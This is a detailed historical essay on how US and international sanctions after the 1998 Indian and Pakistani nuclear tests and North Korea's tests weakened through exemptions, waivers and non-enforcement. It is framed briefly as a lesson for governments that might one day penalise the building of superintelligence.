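# How sanctions eroded after the nuclear tests of India, Pakistan and North Korea, and what this suggests about AI

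## The nuclear tests and the penalties that awaited them

Nine states have nuclear weapons. International law recognises five of them, the United States, Russia, China, France and the United Kingdom, as nuclear-weapon states, but not India, Pakistan, Israel or North Korea. India and Pakistan tested weapons in May 1998, North Korea tested six times between 2006 and 2017, and other governments imposed penalties on all three. All three still have their weapons, but the penalties have weakened. The United States had dropped its 1998 test sanctions on India and Pakistan by the end of 2001. The United Nations sanctions on North Korea remain law, but states enforce them less and less.

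Governments may one day threaten to punish any state or company that builds superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human ability in almost every field. Would they impose the punishment, and keep it in place, once someone had built it?

### Who counts as a nuclear-weapon state

The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) dates from 1968 and came into force in 1970, and almost every state now belongs to it. Article IX, in the text on the UN disarmament office's page *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that made and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967, whatever the size of its present arsenal. Every other member joins as a non-nuclear-weapon state and promises not to make or acquire nuclear weapons. It also accepts safeguards, which are inspections and accounting by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) to check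 that civilian nuclear material stays in civilian use.

The date is also very hard to change. An amendment needs approval from a majority of the members and from all five nuclear-weapon states, so any one of the five can block it. A country that first tests after that date therefore cannot become a recognized nuclear-weapon state by waiting. It can stay outside the treaty or give up its weapons and join, as South Africa did.

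India and Pakistan had not joined the NPT, so they did not break it by testing. India rejected the treaty as discriminatory, and Pakistan said it would sign when India did, according to the Congressional Research Service's *India-Pakistan Nuclear Tests and U.S. Response*, a November 1998 briefing for the US Congress. In June 1998 the UN Security Council unanimously adopted *Security Council resolution 1172 (1998) on international peace and security* (United Nations, 1998). In it, the Council condemned both countries' tests, called on both governments to stop their weapons programmes, and recalled that neither could have the status of a nuclear-weapon state. But the Council ordered no sanctions and only "encouraged" other states to withhold exports that might help the two programmes.

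Unlike India and Pakistan, North Korea joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in 1985. It joined grudgingly, du Preez and Potter (2003) write in *North Korea's Withdrawal From the NPT*, because the Soviet Union had made membership a condition of help with nuclear research. It delayed its safeguards agreement until 1992, and IAEA inspectors soon found inconsistencies in its figures. The agency demanded special inspections in February 1993, and the next month North Korea announced that it would leave the treaty. It suspended that announcement in June, on the last day of the required three months' notice. On 10 January 2003 it again announced its withdrawal and claimed that it would take effect the next day, arguing that it had already served its notice a decade earlier.

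Lawyers were unsure whether North Korea's withdrawal from the treaty was legally valid. Article X lets a member leave if it decides that "extraordinary events" have endangered its supreme interests, and each member judges this for itself. Kirgis (2003) concluded in *North Korea's Withdrawal from the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty* that North Korea had failed to give proper notice, but that this did not necessarily void the withdrawal, because the treaty frames notice as a promise, not a condition. Du Preez and Potter reported a general view that the exit would take effect on 10 April 2003, three months after the announcement. The three governments that act as the treaty's official keepers issued no statement either way.

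The Security Council has treated the matter as open. After the first North Korean test, in October 2006, it demanded that the government retract its withdrawal (UN News, *Security Council imposes sanctions on DPR Korea after its claimed nuclear test*). The resolution also repeats the Council's earlier wording on India and Pakistan, saying that North Korea "cannot have the status of a nuclear-weapon state" ("The World and Japan" Database, 2006). Neither side has changed its position in the twenty years since. In May 2026 North Korea's UN envoy declared that the treaty would not bind his country under any circumstances (Blackburn, 2026, *North Korea not bound by nuclear non-proliferation treaty, UN envoy says*). In November the G7 foreign ministers again called for complete denuclearisation, and the North Korean foreign minister denounced them for it (Kim, 2026, *North Korea's top diplomat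 denounces G7 for demanding denuclearization*). No other state has announced that it is leaving, though members of Iran's parliament were debating an exit that same month (Euronews, 2026, *Iran MPs debate possible shift in nuclear doctrine and exit from NPT*).

Du Preez and Potter point out that India and Pakistan never agreed not to build nuclear weapons, whereas North Korea pursued them in violation of its commitments. This legal difference gave the Security Council better grounds for punishing North Korea. It probably does not fully explain how the three countries were treated, because India and Pakistan have the same legal standing and still fared very differently later.

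### India's first explosion and the rules it prompted

India set off its first nuclear device in May 1974 and called it a "peaceful nuclear explosion". The plutonium came from a reactor that Canada had sold to India, and the United States had supplied heavy water, which the reactor needed to run. The National Security Archive's *Declassified Documents Show Henry Kissinger's Major Role in the 1974 Initiative* (2014) includes a record of Kissinger, then US Secretary of State, telling Canada's foreign minister that American safeguards had been "lousy" too. When the minister asked how anyone could stop the technology from spreading further, Kissinger evidently had no answer.

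Part of the trouble was that the NPT required its members to put safeguards on the nuclear material and equipment they exported, but not on technology as such. The treaty also did not bind France, a major exporter that had refused to sign it. Kissinger approved quiet talks among the main suppliers, and seven of them began meeting in London in 1975: the United States, the Soviet Union, the United Kingdom, France, West Germany, Japan and Canada. France feared that they would look like a cartel of nuclear "haves" and joined only after Kissinger promised that the group would decide by consensus. The seven became the Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG), and the IAEA published the group's guidelines in 1978.

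The guidelines are not binding under international law, and they work only as far as each member applies them. George Vest, the American official who did much to set up the group, judged that they had closed many loopholes but could not stop a country from developing a weapon with its own resources. In 2008 the members agreed to exempt India, whose nuclear explosion had led to the group's creation.

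Congress also responded to India's 1974 test, and Hathaway lists the resulting laws in *Confrontation and Retreat*. The Symington Amendment of 1976 barred most American aid to countries that traded in uranium-enrichment equipment outside international safeguards. The Glenn Amendment of 1977 required sanctions on any non-nuclear-weapon state that exploded a nuclear device. Congress used the NPT's definition of that term, so the law covered India and Pakistan even though they had refused the treaty. In 1994, Senator John Glenn wrote a further law that raised the penalties for a test. This law shaped the first American response in 1998, as Rydell (1999), who helped Glenn draft it, recounts in *Giving Nonproliferation Norms Teeth*.

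### The tests of 1998 and after

India tested five nuclear devices on 11 and 13 May 1998. The tests took American intelligence completely by surprise, according to the Congressional Research Service. Pakistan claimed five tests on 28 May and one more on 30 May. President Clinton imposed sanctions on India on 13 May and on Pakistan on 30 May. Japan suspended aid loans to India reportedly worth nearly $1 billion, and Germany, Australia, the Netherlands, Sweden and Denmark announced measures of their own. Japan and the European governments also backed the United States in postponing World Bank loans to India.

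North Korea tested nuclear weapons on 9 October 2006, 25 May 2009, 12 February 2013, 6 January 2016, 9 September 2016 and 3 September 2017. These dates come from *Detecting Nuclear Weapon Test Explosions* by CTBTO, which runs the worldwide network of stations that detect nuclear explosions. The network was only 60 per cent complete in 2006 and the first explosion was small, yet more than 20 seismic stations detected it. Two weeks later a station in Yellowknife, Canada, 7,500 kilometres away, found traces of radioactive xenon, which confirmed that the blast was nuclear. More than 100 stations registered the sixth test, the largest. In September 2026 North Korea rejected an international call to stop testing, according to CNA's *North Korea rejects call to halt nuclear tests* (2026).

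A nuclear test is public, and outsiders can date it to the second. That makes it a convenient but late marker of nuclear breakout, the step by which a state that was not an accepted nuclear power acquires a working weapon. India had exploded a device in 1974, long before its 1998 tests. Pakistan probably became able to make a weapon at some point in the 1980s. By 2003, three years before North Korea's first test, analysts widely believed it had enough plutonium for one or two bombs. A penalty triggered by a test punishes a state for demonstrating a weapon it may have had for years, so even a threat that prevented tests might have done little to prevent states from building bombs.

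### Two jobs for one penalty

The state that imposes a sanction is called the sender, and the state it falls on is the target. The sender may want to deter a nuclear test, or to punish one that has already happened in the hope that the target will give up the weapon or at least go no further. A penalty can serve one of these aims well and the other badly.

Successful deterrence is hard to see because nothing happens. The best candidate in South Asia dates from late 1995, when the Indian government of Narasimha Rao reportedly backed away from a test after strong American diplomatic pressure. The episode is weak evidence for sanctions, because the pressure was diplomatic and Congressional Research Service analysts thought a change of government in Delhi best explained why India held back in 1995 and tested in 1998. They also thought Pakistan's leaders had waited for India to test first because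 they expected a harsher international response if they went first. If so, the prospect of punishment delayed a Pakistani test but did not rule one out. After India tested, Clinton sent Deputy Secretary of State Strobe Talbott to dissuade Pakistan from testing in response, but Pakistan tested within about two weeks of India's last explosion.

Reversal is harder than deterrence, because no penalty can undo an explosion or make a country's engineers forget what they have learned. The government imposing the penalty can still hope for restraint, such as a promise not to test again, or for an example that other governments will notice. Du Preez and Potter worried about the example. They called the reaction to the 1998 tests "muted and ineffectual", and thought that a similar reaction to North Korea would make the treaty's loyal members doubt the benefits of their loyalty.

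Deterring a test and bargaining for restraint afterwards also call for different designs. A threat deters best when the target believes that nobody can call it off. Rydell defended the American laws on similar grounds, arguing that a test without a penalty would be a "virtual invitation" to others. Bargaining requires a penalty that the sender can lift in exchange for something. One option that the Congressional Research Service gave Congress in 1998 was to let the president waive the sanctions in return for specific steps by India and Pakistan. Lifting a sanction therefore does not in itself show that it failed, because that depends on what the sender got in return.

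When sanctions gain the sender little, the tests begin to look like a fait accompli, a change made before others can stop it, which they must then accept or work to reverse. Within five years of the South Asian tests, Du Preez and Potter wrote that most members of the NPT did not endorse the Indian and Pakistani weapons but were "living with" them and cooperating with both countries in many other ways.

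### How a sanction erodes

A sanction erodes when it loses its force through a change in the rules or through neglect of them. It can happen in several ways:

- Exemption takes a type of trade, or a whole country, out of the rule. In July 1998 Congress exempted the financing of food and farm exports to India and Pakistan for one year.
- A waiver is a president's decision, under authority from Congress, not to apply a sanction that stays on the books. Clinton used a new one-year authority to ease some of the economic sanctions in November 1998.
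- Repeal removes the sanction from the law. Congress has never done this to the Glenn Amendment, which still awaits the next state to test.
- Expiry means that a measure lapses because nobody renews it. The mandate of the UN's Panel of Experts, which reported on breaches of the North Korea sanctions, ran out in April 2024.
- Non-enforcement leaves the law as it stands while states stop applying it. North Korea has sent troops and artillery shells to Russia for the war in Ukraine, and observers believe that it gets military and economic help in return, although UN resolutions forbid the arms trade.

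| | Tests | Standing under the NPT | Who punished | Form of erosion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| India | 11 and 13 May 1998 (first explosion May 1974) | Never joined | United States, Japan, Germany, Australia, the Netherlands, Sweden, Denmark | Exemption and waiver from 1998; exemption from NSG rules in 2008 |
| Pakistan | 28 and 30 May 1998 | Never joined | Chiefly the United States | Exemption and waiver from 1998 |
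| North Korea | Six, from October 2006 to September 2017 | Joined 1985, announced withdrawal 2003 | UN Security Council, plus national sanctions | Non-enforcement; expiry of the monitors' mandate in 2024 |

### What the evidence can show

Statutes, votes and presidential orders show the dates when a government imposed and lifted a penalty, but they are much weaker evidence of motive. A senator who voted for a waiver may have thought the sanctions were failing, or may have wanted to please farmers at home.

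Share prices and exchange rates in the days around a test give a rough measure of what investors expected the sanctions to cost. But India and Pakistan tested during the Asian financial crisis, which was also moving those prices.

Diplomatic records come closest to showing what officials thought in private, but governments release them decades late and with gaps. The American papers on the founding of the NSG are open, for instance, but when the National Security Archive published its collection, French law had in effect closed the matching French files indefinitely.

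The Panel of Experts monitored the sanctions on North Korea until April 2024, and the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team, a group of eleven states that works outside the UN, has done so since October 2024. Their reports can establish particular breaches and so set a minimum for the scale of evasion. They are a poor guide to trends, because the number of known breaches can fall when monitors lose access.

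These cases include only states that tested, and leave out any government that stayed away from the bomb because it feared sanctions. This selection effect may make sanctions look weaker than they are. Statistical studies try to correct for it by including states that never tested, but they have few cases to work with, since only a few dozen countries have ever seriously considered a nuclear weapon.

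## How the United States imposed and undid its 1998 sanctions

President Clinton had little to decide in May 1998. Under the Glenn Amendment he had only to determine that a non-nuclear-weapon state had exploded a nuclear device. He then had to report this to Congress and impose seven penalties "forthwith". The Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Sanctions*, a legal history that its analysts updated in October 2001, reprints the list. The US government had to:

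1. end foreign aid, except humanitarian aid and food;
2. end arms sales and cancel licences to export military equipment;
3. end military financing, which helps foreign governments buy American arms;
4. deny credit, loan guarantees and other financial help from any US government agency;
5. oppose loans from international institutions such as the World Bank and the International Monetary Fund (IMF);
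6. forbid American banks to lend to the target's government, except for food purchases;
7. block exports of specific goods and technology, particularly "dual-use" goods that have both civilian and military uses.

No president had used the law before, and no agency had written rules for it. Congress had not defined terms such as "country" and "humanitarian assistance". Officials therefore had to work out, for example, whether a ban on lending to the Indian government covered the many banks it owned.

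Congress had also given the president no way to end the sanctions. It is unclear whether this was deliberate. The same 1994 act punished people who finance proliferation, but let that penalty end after twelve months if the president made certain findings. Congress wrote nothing similar for countries that test, and the Congressional Research Service found no explanation in the legislative history. Because the offence was the explosion itself, a country could not earn relief through good behaviour. This made the law a firm threat, but after a test the president could not offer relief on his own authority.

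Clinton could still have delayed the sanctions for up to 30 days of congressional session by certifying that imposing them immediately would harm national security. Certifying this would also have allowed the Senate to consider, under faster procedures, a resolution letting him waive them. After India's first explosions, on 11 May, American officials told the Indian government that it could avoid sanctions by renouncing further tests and the deployment of weapons. India exploded two more devices on 13 May, and Clinton signed the formal determination that day. He did not delay the sanctions on Pakistan either, and signed its determination on 30 May. From then on he needed a new act of Congress to lift any of the sanctions.

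Clinton had more room in deciding how strictly to apply the penalties. The plan his administration published on 18 June was milder than the statute. Agencies honoured loans and guarantees they had already approved. The State Department said repeatedly that the president would issue executive orders to stop American banks lending to the Indian and Pakistani governments. He never did, according to the Congressional Research Service's 1998 briefing, and for nearly six months the banks decided for themselves what the law required. On 21 July officials announced that the United States would not oppose Pakistan's negotiations with the IMF, although the law obliged it to oppose any resulting loan. They pointed out that the United States had no veto over such loans, so other members could approve the money. One official said the government had never intended to "precipitate economic collapse".

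### Wheat, then everything else

The first law to loosen the sanctions was about wheat. Congress had exempted food from the penalties on aid, bank loans and exports, but not from the ban on government credit. Pakistan was the leading foreign buyer of American white wheat and financed almost all its American wheat with US export guarantees. It was due to hold an auction for 365,000 tonnes on 15 July.

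Senator Ron Wyden of Oregon warned, "We are six days away from a disaster." The Senate skipped the usual committee review and voted 98 to 0 to exempt farm credits until the end of September 1999. The House followed, Clinton signed the bill on 14 July, and American farmers won the contract the next day. The same law permanently exempted medicine and fertiliser. Hathaway notes that hardly anyone in the House debate mentioned non-proliferation, and that the members who usually spoke on it stayed away.

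John Glenn, still a senator, had forced his colleagues to remove a much wider presidential waiver from the wheat bill by threatening a filibuster. About a week later, on 15 July, the Senate adopted a similar waiver by voice vote, as an amendment from Sam Brownback, a Republican from Kansas. Glenn was away training for a space shuttle flight, and an insider later conceded to Hathaway that the timing was not entirely an accident.

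Brownback's amendment became the India-Pakistan Relief Act, which Clinton signed on 21 October 1998 as part of a large spending law. It let him waive four of the seven penalties for one year: those on aid, government credit, international loans and bank lending. The bans on arms sales, military financing and sensitive exports stayed. Two days before the Senate vote, Assistant Secretary of State Karl Inderfurth had asked for authority to waive all the sanctions, and said the administration would use it only if India and Pakistan made "substantial progress" on the administration's security aims. Congress gave the president narrower authority and did not require such progress, only that he consult four committees first.

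Clinton announced the waivers on 7 November and signed them on 1 December. He restored Export-Import Bank financing for American exports, government insurance for American investments abroad, and military training programmes, and he lifted the restrictions on commercial banks. The law allowed him to waive more of the penalty on international loans, but he waived it only for an IMF-led rescue of Pakistan.

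Yet export controls were growing more detailed at the same time. On 19 November the Commerce Department added more than 200 Indian and nearly 100 Pakistani organisations to the Entity List in its regulations. American firms could sell these organisations almost nothing without a licence.

The one-year waiver ran out on 21 October 1999. In June, Under Secretary of State Stuart Eizenstat had reportedly told a House committee that the administration favoured "full and permanent waiver authority" for all the Glenn sanctions on India and Pakistan. Congress granted that authority in a section of the defence spending law that Clinton signed on 25 October. The president could now waive all seven penalties, as well as older restrictions on Pakistan, with no time limit. To waive the three penalties that concerned arms and sensitive exports, he had to certify to Congress that applying them would not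 serve national security.

Congress also added a condition that the Glenn Amendment had lacked. Either country's waivers end if it explodes another device or does anything else the amendment punishes, such as giving a device to a non-nuclear-weapon state. A new test would therefore bring back the old sanctions, along with any that the test itself triggered. This condition is the most durable deterrent to come out of the episode, but either country could still build more warheads or missiles without losing its waivers.

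The Pakistani army overthrew the elected government on 12 October 1999, one day after House and Senate negotiators had settled the text of the bill. Both houses passed it within two days of the coup, and only one member spoke on the floor to question the sanctions relief for Pakistan.

Clinton treated the two countries differently when he used the new authority on 27 October. India's waiver covered export finance, bank loans, farm credits, military training and funds for conserving elephants, rhinoceroses and tigers. Pakistan's covered only bank loans and farm credits, since the coup had triggered a separate ban on aid. The earlier waivers had lapsed six days before, so the sanctions seem to have formally come back into force in between.

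The United States next removed 51 Indian organisations from the Entity List in March 2000. The Congressional Research Service's legal history gives that date in one passage and March 2001 in another, but the removal notice, the Bureau of Export Administration's *Export Administration Regulations Entity List* (2000), took effect on 17 March 2000. A footnote in the legal history cites the same notice.

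Because of the error, a decision that Clinton's government made just before he visited India that month looks like an early move by George W. Bush's government. The 51 organisations included two parachute factories, a food research laboratory and the Tata Institute of Fundamental Research. The bureau kept its policy of refusing nuclear- and missile-related goods to every Indian and Pakistani organisation.

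### What Washington asked for and what it got

The waivers should be judged against what India and Pakistan gave in return. The Security Council had demanded the most, in Resolution 1172 of June 1998. It told both countries to stop testing and urged them to join the NPT and the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT), which bans all nuclear explosions. They were to join both "without delay and without conditions", according to the United Nations' *Resolution 1172 (1998) Unanimously Adopted* (1998). The Council also called on them not to deploy nuclear weapons, and to stop developing missiles that could carry them and producing fissile material, the plutonium and highly enriched uranium used in bombs.

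Washington published its own goals alongside its sanctions plan on 18 June. They were similar to the Council's but left out NPT membership, which American analysts thought most unlikely. The table compares the main demands with what had happened by the time Bush lifted the last sanctions.

| Demand | What India and Pakistan did by September 2001 |
|---|---|
| Stop testing | Both declared moratoria in 1998 and kept to them |
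| Sign the CTBT | Both prime ministers said in September 1998 that they were prepared to join within a year; neither country signed |
| Stop producing fissile material | Both agreed in July 1998 to join talks on a treaty; neither announced a halt |
| Do not deploy or test missiles or nuclear weapons | Both tested nuclear-capable missiles; India published a draft doctrine for weapons on land, at sea and in the air |
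| Tighten export controls | Both took some steps, which the White House credited in November 1998 |
| Reduce tension over Kashmir | Talks resumed in late 1998; the two armies fought at Kargil in mid-1999 |

Deputy Secretary of State Strobe Talbott pursued these goals in talks with Jaswant Singh, a senior Indian official who later became foreign minister, and in parallel with Pakistan's foreign secretary. By November 1998 he had held about half a dozen rounds. In a speech in Washington that month, he set out five requests, which covered the test-ban treaty, fissile material, missiles, export controls and direct talks between India and Pakistan. He said that the United States would never concede, "even by implication", that either country was a nuclear-weapon state under the NPT. But he accepted that progress had to rest on how the two countries saw their own national interests.

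Besides the sanctions, Talbott used a possible visit by Clinton as an inducement. In a letter to Singh from the summer of 1998, which the Wilson Center Digital Archive has published in declassified form, he discussed a trip to India that Clinton hoped to make that November. Talbott wrote that he and the secretary of state could recommend it only after "decisive progress" on four arms-control issues. Clinton did not go until March 2000, when India had still not signed the test-ban treaty.

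Another declassified paper suggests that the first waivers came before any deal was concluded. *Memorandum to General Ralston* (Talbott, 1998), dated 27 November 1998, nearly three weeks after Clinton announced the waivers, describes Talbott's latest meeting with Singh, in Rome. The two men had sketched a "roadmap" for a follow-up round. They were still planning how to negotiate after the United States had waived the main economic penalties on India.

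The United States also had not extracted the one large promise that India kept, its moratorium on nuclear tests. The Indian government announced the moratorium soon after its tests, and in September Prime Minister Vajpayee told the UN General Assembly that India had thereby "already accepted the basic obligation" of the test ban treaty. It is uncertain how much India gave up, since American experts disagreed about whether its five tests had yielded enough data for its weapons. Pressure did more to restrain Pakistan, which reportedly agreed to the fissile material talks because Washington had cleared the way for IMF money. Pakistan still went on to fight at Kargil and test missiles.

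The US Senate also undercut Washington's main request, that India and Pakistan join the test-ban treaty, by voting the treaty down on 13 October 1999. Congress passed the permanent waiver the same week.

### Why Congress gave way

Hathaway attributes the reversal mostly to American politics. Farmers and their senators were the first to push for relief from the sanctions. Business groups, drawn by an Indian market that had been opening since 1991, lobbied to lift the rest. The number of Indian-Americans had tripled from 387,000 in 1980 to about 1.2 million in 1997, and they were prosperous, gave to both parties and lived in almost every congressional district. By mid-1999 the India caucus in the House had 115 members, more than a quarter of the chamber.

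Fears about Pakistan's stability strengthened its case for relief from sanctions. Senator Richard Lugar warned that an unstable Pakistan with nuclear weapons was "not in our interests", and others worried that a bankrupt government might sell its technology to Iran. Some members of Congress had also begun to see India as a counterweight to China.

Farm interests and fear of collapse better explain the relief for Pakistan, while business and ethnic politics explain more of the relief for India. Indian-American votes can't explain the wheat exemption, which mattered mainly because of Pakistan. Pakistan had a tenth as many emigrants in the United States as India and no caucus in Congress, and the India caucus was an obstacle to relief for it. Both Brownback amendments went through the Senate and then a conference committee, which spared the administration a separate House vote that the caucus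 might have won.

The White House gave a different reason for the November 1998 waivers, describing them as a response to "positive steps" by both countries. Some evidence supports this. The moratoria, the September speeches on the treaty and the agreement to join the fissile material talks all came before the waivers. Clinton also waived less than Congress had allowed, limiting the waivers to specific programmes and continuing to oppose most international loans. If he had only wanted to be rid of the sanctions, he would probably have used all his authority at once.

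The sequence of events fits Hathaway's account better, however. The Senate voted for the waiver in July 1998, two months before either prime minister spoke about the treaty at the UN, and required nothing from India or Pakistan in return. That November, analysts at the Congressional Research Service wrote that the two countries had probably drawn the obvious conclusion that Congress cared more about American exports than about strengthening the president's bargaining position. Both had declined to discuss concessions in exchange for sanctions relief.

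The events of 1999 are a better test of whether waivers rewarded restraint, because India and Pakistan both showed less of it. India published a draft nuclear doctrine, Pakistani forces crossed into Kargil, both countries tested missiles, and neither joined the test-ban treaty by the date they had spoken of. If waivers rewarded restraint, Clinton should have let some of them lapse. Instead, he renewed India's and narrowed Pakistan's after a coup there. Congress meanwhile made the waiver authority permanent.

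*Feasible deals with India and Pakistan after the nuclear tests*, published in *Asian Survey* in 1998 while the talks were still going on, set out three possible outcomes. In the first, India and Pakistan would join the treaty and the United States would lift its economic sanctions. In the second, the two countries would settle for cooperation with the treaty's organisation and more open export controls. In the third, American commercial interests would wear the sanctions down without any substantive agreement. The third is mostly what happened, although India and Pakistan also voluntarily stopped testing, which the United States could point to.

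Hathaway thinks members of Congress had some reason to pass sanctions that they then abandoned. Mandatory sanctions give Congress a voice in foreign policy, which presidents otherwise dominate, and let it warn foreign governments in advance. Members get these benefits when they pass the law, while farmers and exporters bear the cost only if a country tests a nuclear weapon. He expected Congress to keep passing such laws and then recoiling from the results.

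### India's relief was coming before September 11

When Bush took office in January 2001, the main sanctions still in force against India were the bans on arms and sensitive exports and US opposition to most international loans. His officials wanted to lift them. In May, Christina Rocca, his nominee to run South Asia policy at the State Department, told senators that "the sanctions have to go", according to Comparative Connections' *Visible to the Naked Eye*. In July she announced a review of the sanctions.

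Rediff, citing diplomatic sources, reported that by mid-August Deputy Secretary of State Richard Armitage had promised India's ambassador that the department would take the matter to Congress after the summer recess. The sources told reporters to keep their "eyes and ears open in the month of September".

Members of Congress were pressing Bush to ease the sanctions. On 24 August Joseph Biden, the Democratic chairman of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, urged him to lift the economic sanctions on India. Four days later the senior Democrat on the House International Relations Committee did the same. On 5 September about 50 members of the House asked Bush to reconsider the Entity List. After the 11 September attacks, Secretary of State Colin Powell said he had decided "some weeks ago" to recommend lifting some of the sanctions, according to Disarmament Diplomacy's *US Lifts 1998 South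 Asia Sanctions* (2001). He was speaking with hindsight, but the August letters and promises support his account.

The announcement had been delayed largely because of Pakistan. Wagner reported in *Bush Waives Nuclear-Related Sanctions on India, Pakistan* that the administration had been preparing India's waiver for several weeks but apparently preferred to waive sanctions on both countries together, and had not decided what to do about Pakistan.

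Some details of India's relief were still unsettled. Biden wanted a permanent repeal only in return for non-proliferation steps, and Armitage said that experts in his department preferred to let the sanctions erode over four or five months. On 6 September the American ambassador in Delhi was still promising to consult Congress fully. *Comparative Connections* concluded that without the September 11 attacks the argument might well have continued into the following year. The attacks therefore probably brought India's relief forward by some months and spared it further bargaining, but the United States had already decided on relief in principle.

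Pakistan's prospects changed far more. Before the attacks, Bush had waived the ban on arms sales to Pakistan only for some spare parts and ammunition, which he did on 9 August so that Pakistani troops could serve as UN peacekeepers in Sierra Leone. In his August letter, Biden had accepted that there was a case for relief, but only once Washington had resolved its concerns about Chinese missile technology reaching Pakistan. On 20 September, with General Musharraf's government backing the American campaign in Afghanistan, Biden welcomed reports that the sanctions on both countries were about to be lifted, although nothing about the missiles had changed in the four weeks since his letter. "We intend to support those who support us," the State Department's spokesman said on 24 September.

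Bush signed the waiver on 22 September, eleven days after the attacks. In the two operative sentences of the White House's *Waiver of Nuclear-Related Sanctions on India and Pakistan* (2001), he certified that the three penalties on arms and sensitive exports would not serve national security, and waived every remaining sanction on both countries under the Glenn Amendment and the older laws. Other penalties on Pakistan, for its coup, its debts and its missile purchases, stayed in place for the time being. According to a later Congressional Research Service briefing, all that remained of the test sanctions was an export list of four Indian and 20 Pakistani organisations, down from hundreds.

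By that time the demands had faded too. The Bush administration was sceptical of the test-ban treaty and stopped setting milestones for India. In his speech of 6 September the ambassador did not discuss nuclear weapons until the sixth of twelve headings, and he did not question India's right to have them.

### Gaps in the legal record

Bush used the same words to lift the sanctions on India and Pakistan, although he had been planning to help India for months and decided on Pakistan within days. The determination does not show this difference because Congress required the phrase about national security, whatever the president's reason for lifting sanctions.

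The votes have a similar weakness. Congress passed the 1998 wheat exemption as a separate bill, so the 98 to 0 vote is good evidence of what senators thought about farm credits. But it passed the two waiver laws as parts of very large spending bills. A member who voted for the 1999 law was voting for more than a quarter of a trillion dollars of defence spending, and may not have known or cared that it contained a section on India and Pakistan.

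The sanctions were also weaker in practice than the statutes suggest. The United States barred its banks from lending to the Indian and Pakistani governments from May to November 1998, but no agency wrote regulations to implement the ban. The statutes could also understate the sanctions' effect, if lenders stayed away from India after the law allowed them to return. When Bush lifted the last penalties, the Indian finance minister, Yashwant Sinha, said that except for some defence supplies the sanctions had "no meaning" for his country's economy. He had an obvious interest in saying so, and his claim can only be tested against figures for trade, lending and share prices.

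## What the 1998 sanctions cost India and Pakistan

Pakistan's finance minister, Ishaq Dar, was less dismissive of the sanctions than Sinha. In June 1999 he said that his government had never expected them to do such serious damage. Dar had reason to blame the sanctions for a sharp slowdown, but the figures are roughly consistent with both men's accounts. India lost a modest amount of foreign money and soon replaced it. Pakistan ran so short of dollars that it stopped paying some of its debts.

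### How to measure the damage

The fullest account is *The Economic Impacts of the 1998 Sanctions on India and Pakistan* (1999) by Daniel Morrow, who had worked at the World Bank since 1979, and Michael Carriere, both then at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. They looked for the damage in the capital account, which records the money flowing into and out of a country. They did not use GDP because they expected sanctions to hit mainly investment, and lower investment takes a long time to slow growth. Sanctions could reduce inflows from foreign governments and their agencies, international lenders such as the IMF and the World Bank, and private investors.

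Private investors had many other reasons to leave South Asia in 1998. To isolate the effect of sanctions, Morrow and Carriere compared share prices in Bombay and Karachi with an index of Asian markets that excluded India and Pakistan. They focused on the days when news of sanctions broke, and read the financial press to see how traders explained the moves. This method filters out shocks that hit all of Asia equally, but not bad news from Delhi or Islamabad that arrived in the same week.

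### The penalties of other governments

Fourteen countries suspended aid programmes, and Japan's were by far the largest. Japan cancelled $1.2 billion in development loans to India, by Morrow and Carriere's figures, which is more than first reported, and $30 million in grants. It also suspended its lending to Pakistan, worth $231 million in 1997–98, and cancelled about $55 million in grants. Germany withheld $168 million from India and Sweden $119 million, while Australia cut only $2.6 million. The United States ended $51.3 million of aid to India, less than a twentieth of what Japan cancelled there.

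The agreement on international lending mattered more. On 12 June 1998 the G8 (the United States, the United Kingdom, France, Germany, Japan, Italy, Canada and Russia) announced that they would oppose new loans to both countries from the IMF, the World Bank and the Asian Development Bank, except for humanitarian purposes. The United States needed allies because it held less than 18 per cent of the votes in the IMF and the World Bank. The G7 (the G8 without Russia) had only about 45 per cent, so a majority also required others, such as the Nordic countries. These countries rarely had to vote, because managers do not present a loan to the board if they learn that holders of a majority of the votes oppose it.

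Under the deal, loans for "basic human needs" would go ahead and the rest would wait, according to a US Treasury spokesman quoted by the Congressional Research Service. American officials used a definition of those needs from 1990, when the G7 restricted lending to China. It covered education, maternal and child health, water and sewage, low-income housing and rural development. The United States therefore did not oppose a $543 million World Bank package for the Indian state of Andhra Pradesh in June 1998. But the bank postponed $450 million for India's power grid and $275 million for roads in the state of Haryana. In all, lenders postponed about $1.2 billion of new loans to India, according to the U.S. International Trade Commission's *Overview and Analysis of the Economic Impact of U.S. Sanctions* (1999).

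### India replaced the money it lost

India's net capital inflow between April and June 1998 was about $4.2 billion lower than in the same months of 1997, a drop equivalent to about 1 per cent of its GDP and 4 per cent of its domestic investment. Its foreign exchange reserves shrank, but this did not cause a panic because they had started at $26 billion, enough to pay for about six months of imports. In August the government sold "Resurgent India Bonds" to Indians living abroad and raised $4.2 billion, roughly matching the shortfall. By October the reserves were above their April level, though India would have to repay the bonds.

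Hardly any of the fall came from aid, the flow that foreign governments controlled most directly. India received $991 million in official loans and grants from April to September 1998, against $1.066 billion a year earlier, and its total for the full fiscal year fell only 5 per cent. The sanctions stopped lenders from promising new money, but lenders kept paying out what they had already promised. The World Bank typically pays out a project loan over four to eight years, so most of what India received in 1998 came from agreements signed long before the tests.

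Private investors caused most of the drop. Foreign investment fell sharply in May and stayed well below 1997 levels, and Indian companies borrowed less abroad. The $4.2 billion probably overstates the effect of the sanctions, because the quarter used for comparison was the last before the Asian financial crisis began in July 1997, and investors had since become less willing to invest in developing countries. But the crisis can't easily explain a sudden fall in May 1998. India had looked like a safe haven that spring, and Bombay shares had been rising while other Asian markets barely moved.

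The share prices that Morrow and Carriere collected give better evidence:

| News | Bombay | Karachi |
|---|---|---|
| First trading after the country's own tests | Fell 6% in three days relative to the rest of Asia | Fell about 15% in a day; rest of Asia fell 4.6% |
| 18 June: Washington published its sanctions plan | Fell almost 10% relative to the rest of Asia | Fell 13% in five days; rest of Asia fell 4.7% |
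| 9 July: US Senate voted to exempt farm credits | Rose about 12% relative to other markets | Hit a record low the next day, on news that IMF money would be late |
| 15 July: Senate adopted the Brownback waiver | Rose 3.7% the next day | Rose almost 7% the next day |
| 7 November: Clinton announced the waivers | No figure | Rose 10.5% in a day |

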